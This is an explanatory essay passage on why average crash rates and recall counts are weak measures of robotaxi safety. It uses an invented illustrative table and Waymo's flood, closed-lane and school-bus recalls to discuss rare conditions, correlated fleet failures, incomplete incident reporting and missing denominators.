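Automated vehicles can also have a low average crash rate and still do worse than human drivers in a particular condition. The following rates of serious crashes per 100 million miles are invented.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| On flooded roads | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| In all other conditions | 19.95 | 0.50 |
| Total | 20.00 | 1.00 |

The robotaxis have 95% fewer serious crashes overall but ten times as many on flooded roads. A city that wants fewer injuries has good reason to welcome the fleet, and its operator has good reason not to run the cars in the rain.

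The problem would also be slow to show up in the crash record. Over 240 million miles, these robotaxis would have about one serious crash on a flooded road. Human drivers as safe as those in the table would have about an 11% chance of at least one such crash over the same distance. Either one crash or none would therefore be weak evidence about whether the robotaxis are worse than people in floods.

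Some dangerous behaviour does not show up in crash rates. The 11 closed-lane entries in autumn 2026 caused no collisions, so they add nothing to Waymo's crash rate. But even if the entries were independent, the absence of collisions is compatible with a collision on up to 24% of such entries. Counting the entries gives an earlier warning than waiting for a car to hit a construction worker, if somebody detects and records them.

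The average also reflects the domain the cars drove in. Kusano and colleagues compared driving on surface streets, so their result provides little information about closed freeway lanes. Waymo launched its freeway service in 2025, but a later average that includes freeways would still consist mostly of ordinary driving and would not separate closed lanes from open ones.

A fleet can also meet a rare condition in many places at once. A storm may flood dozens of streets within an hour, and every car responds to water in the same way. The fleet may have a low expected number of accidents but a much higher chance than human drivers of having several on one day, because human drivers differ in their judgement and can learn from a stranded car ahead. Past averages are a poor guide to this risk if the fleet has not yet met a comparable storm.

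### Why recalls do not give a failure rate

The size of these recalls depends on the size of the fleet, so it doesn't measure how many failures occurred or how dangerous each car is. Waymo's report on the flood recall describes a single event, but the recall covered 3,791 vehicles because they had the same driving system. The autumn closed-lane recall covered 4,488 vehicles after 11 reported entries into closed lanes.

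The record of incidents is incomplete. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation after a media report about one car in Atlanta. The agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred, given the fleet's mileage and its own discussions with Waymo. The Austin school district then documented many more. Few organizations watch flooded roads or closed lanes as closely, so the reported numbers partly depend on how closely each type of incident is monitored.

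A rate also needs a denominator, which for closed lanes is the number of closures the cars encountered. If they encountered 1,000 closures in the weeks when they entered 11, they failed at 1.1% of them. With 100,000 closures, the rate would be 0.011%. A rate of 1.1% would make the system unfit for freeways, while 0.011% might compare well with human drivers, who also enter closed lanes. Miles are a poor substitute because a million miles on open road may include no closures.

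Even the number of recalls is a doubtful measure of safety, because a company that examines its records carefully and reports every defect will file more recalls than one that does not. Waymo reviewed events without injuries and recalled its fleet over them, as an operator with a working safety process should. But the same filings show that some of its remedies failed. To judge the remedies, regulators would need to know how many closures, flooded roads and stopped school buses each software version encountered, and how many it handled safely. Waymo could probably estimate these numbers from its driving logs, but recall reports need not include them.
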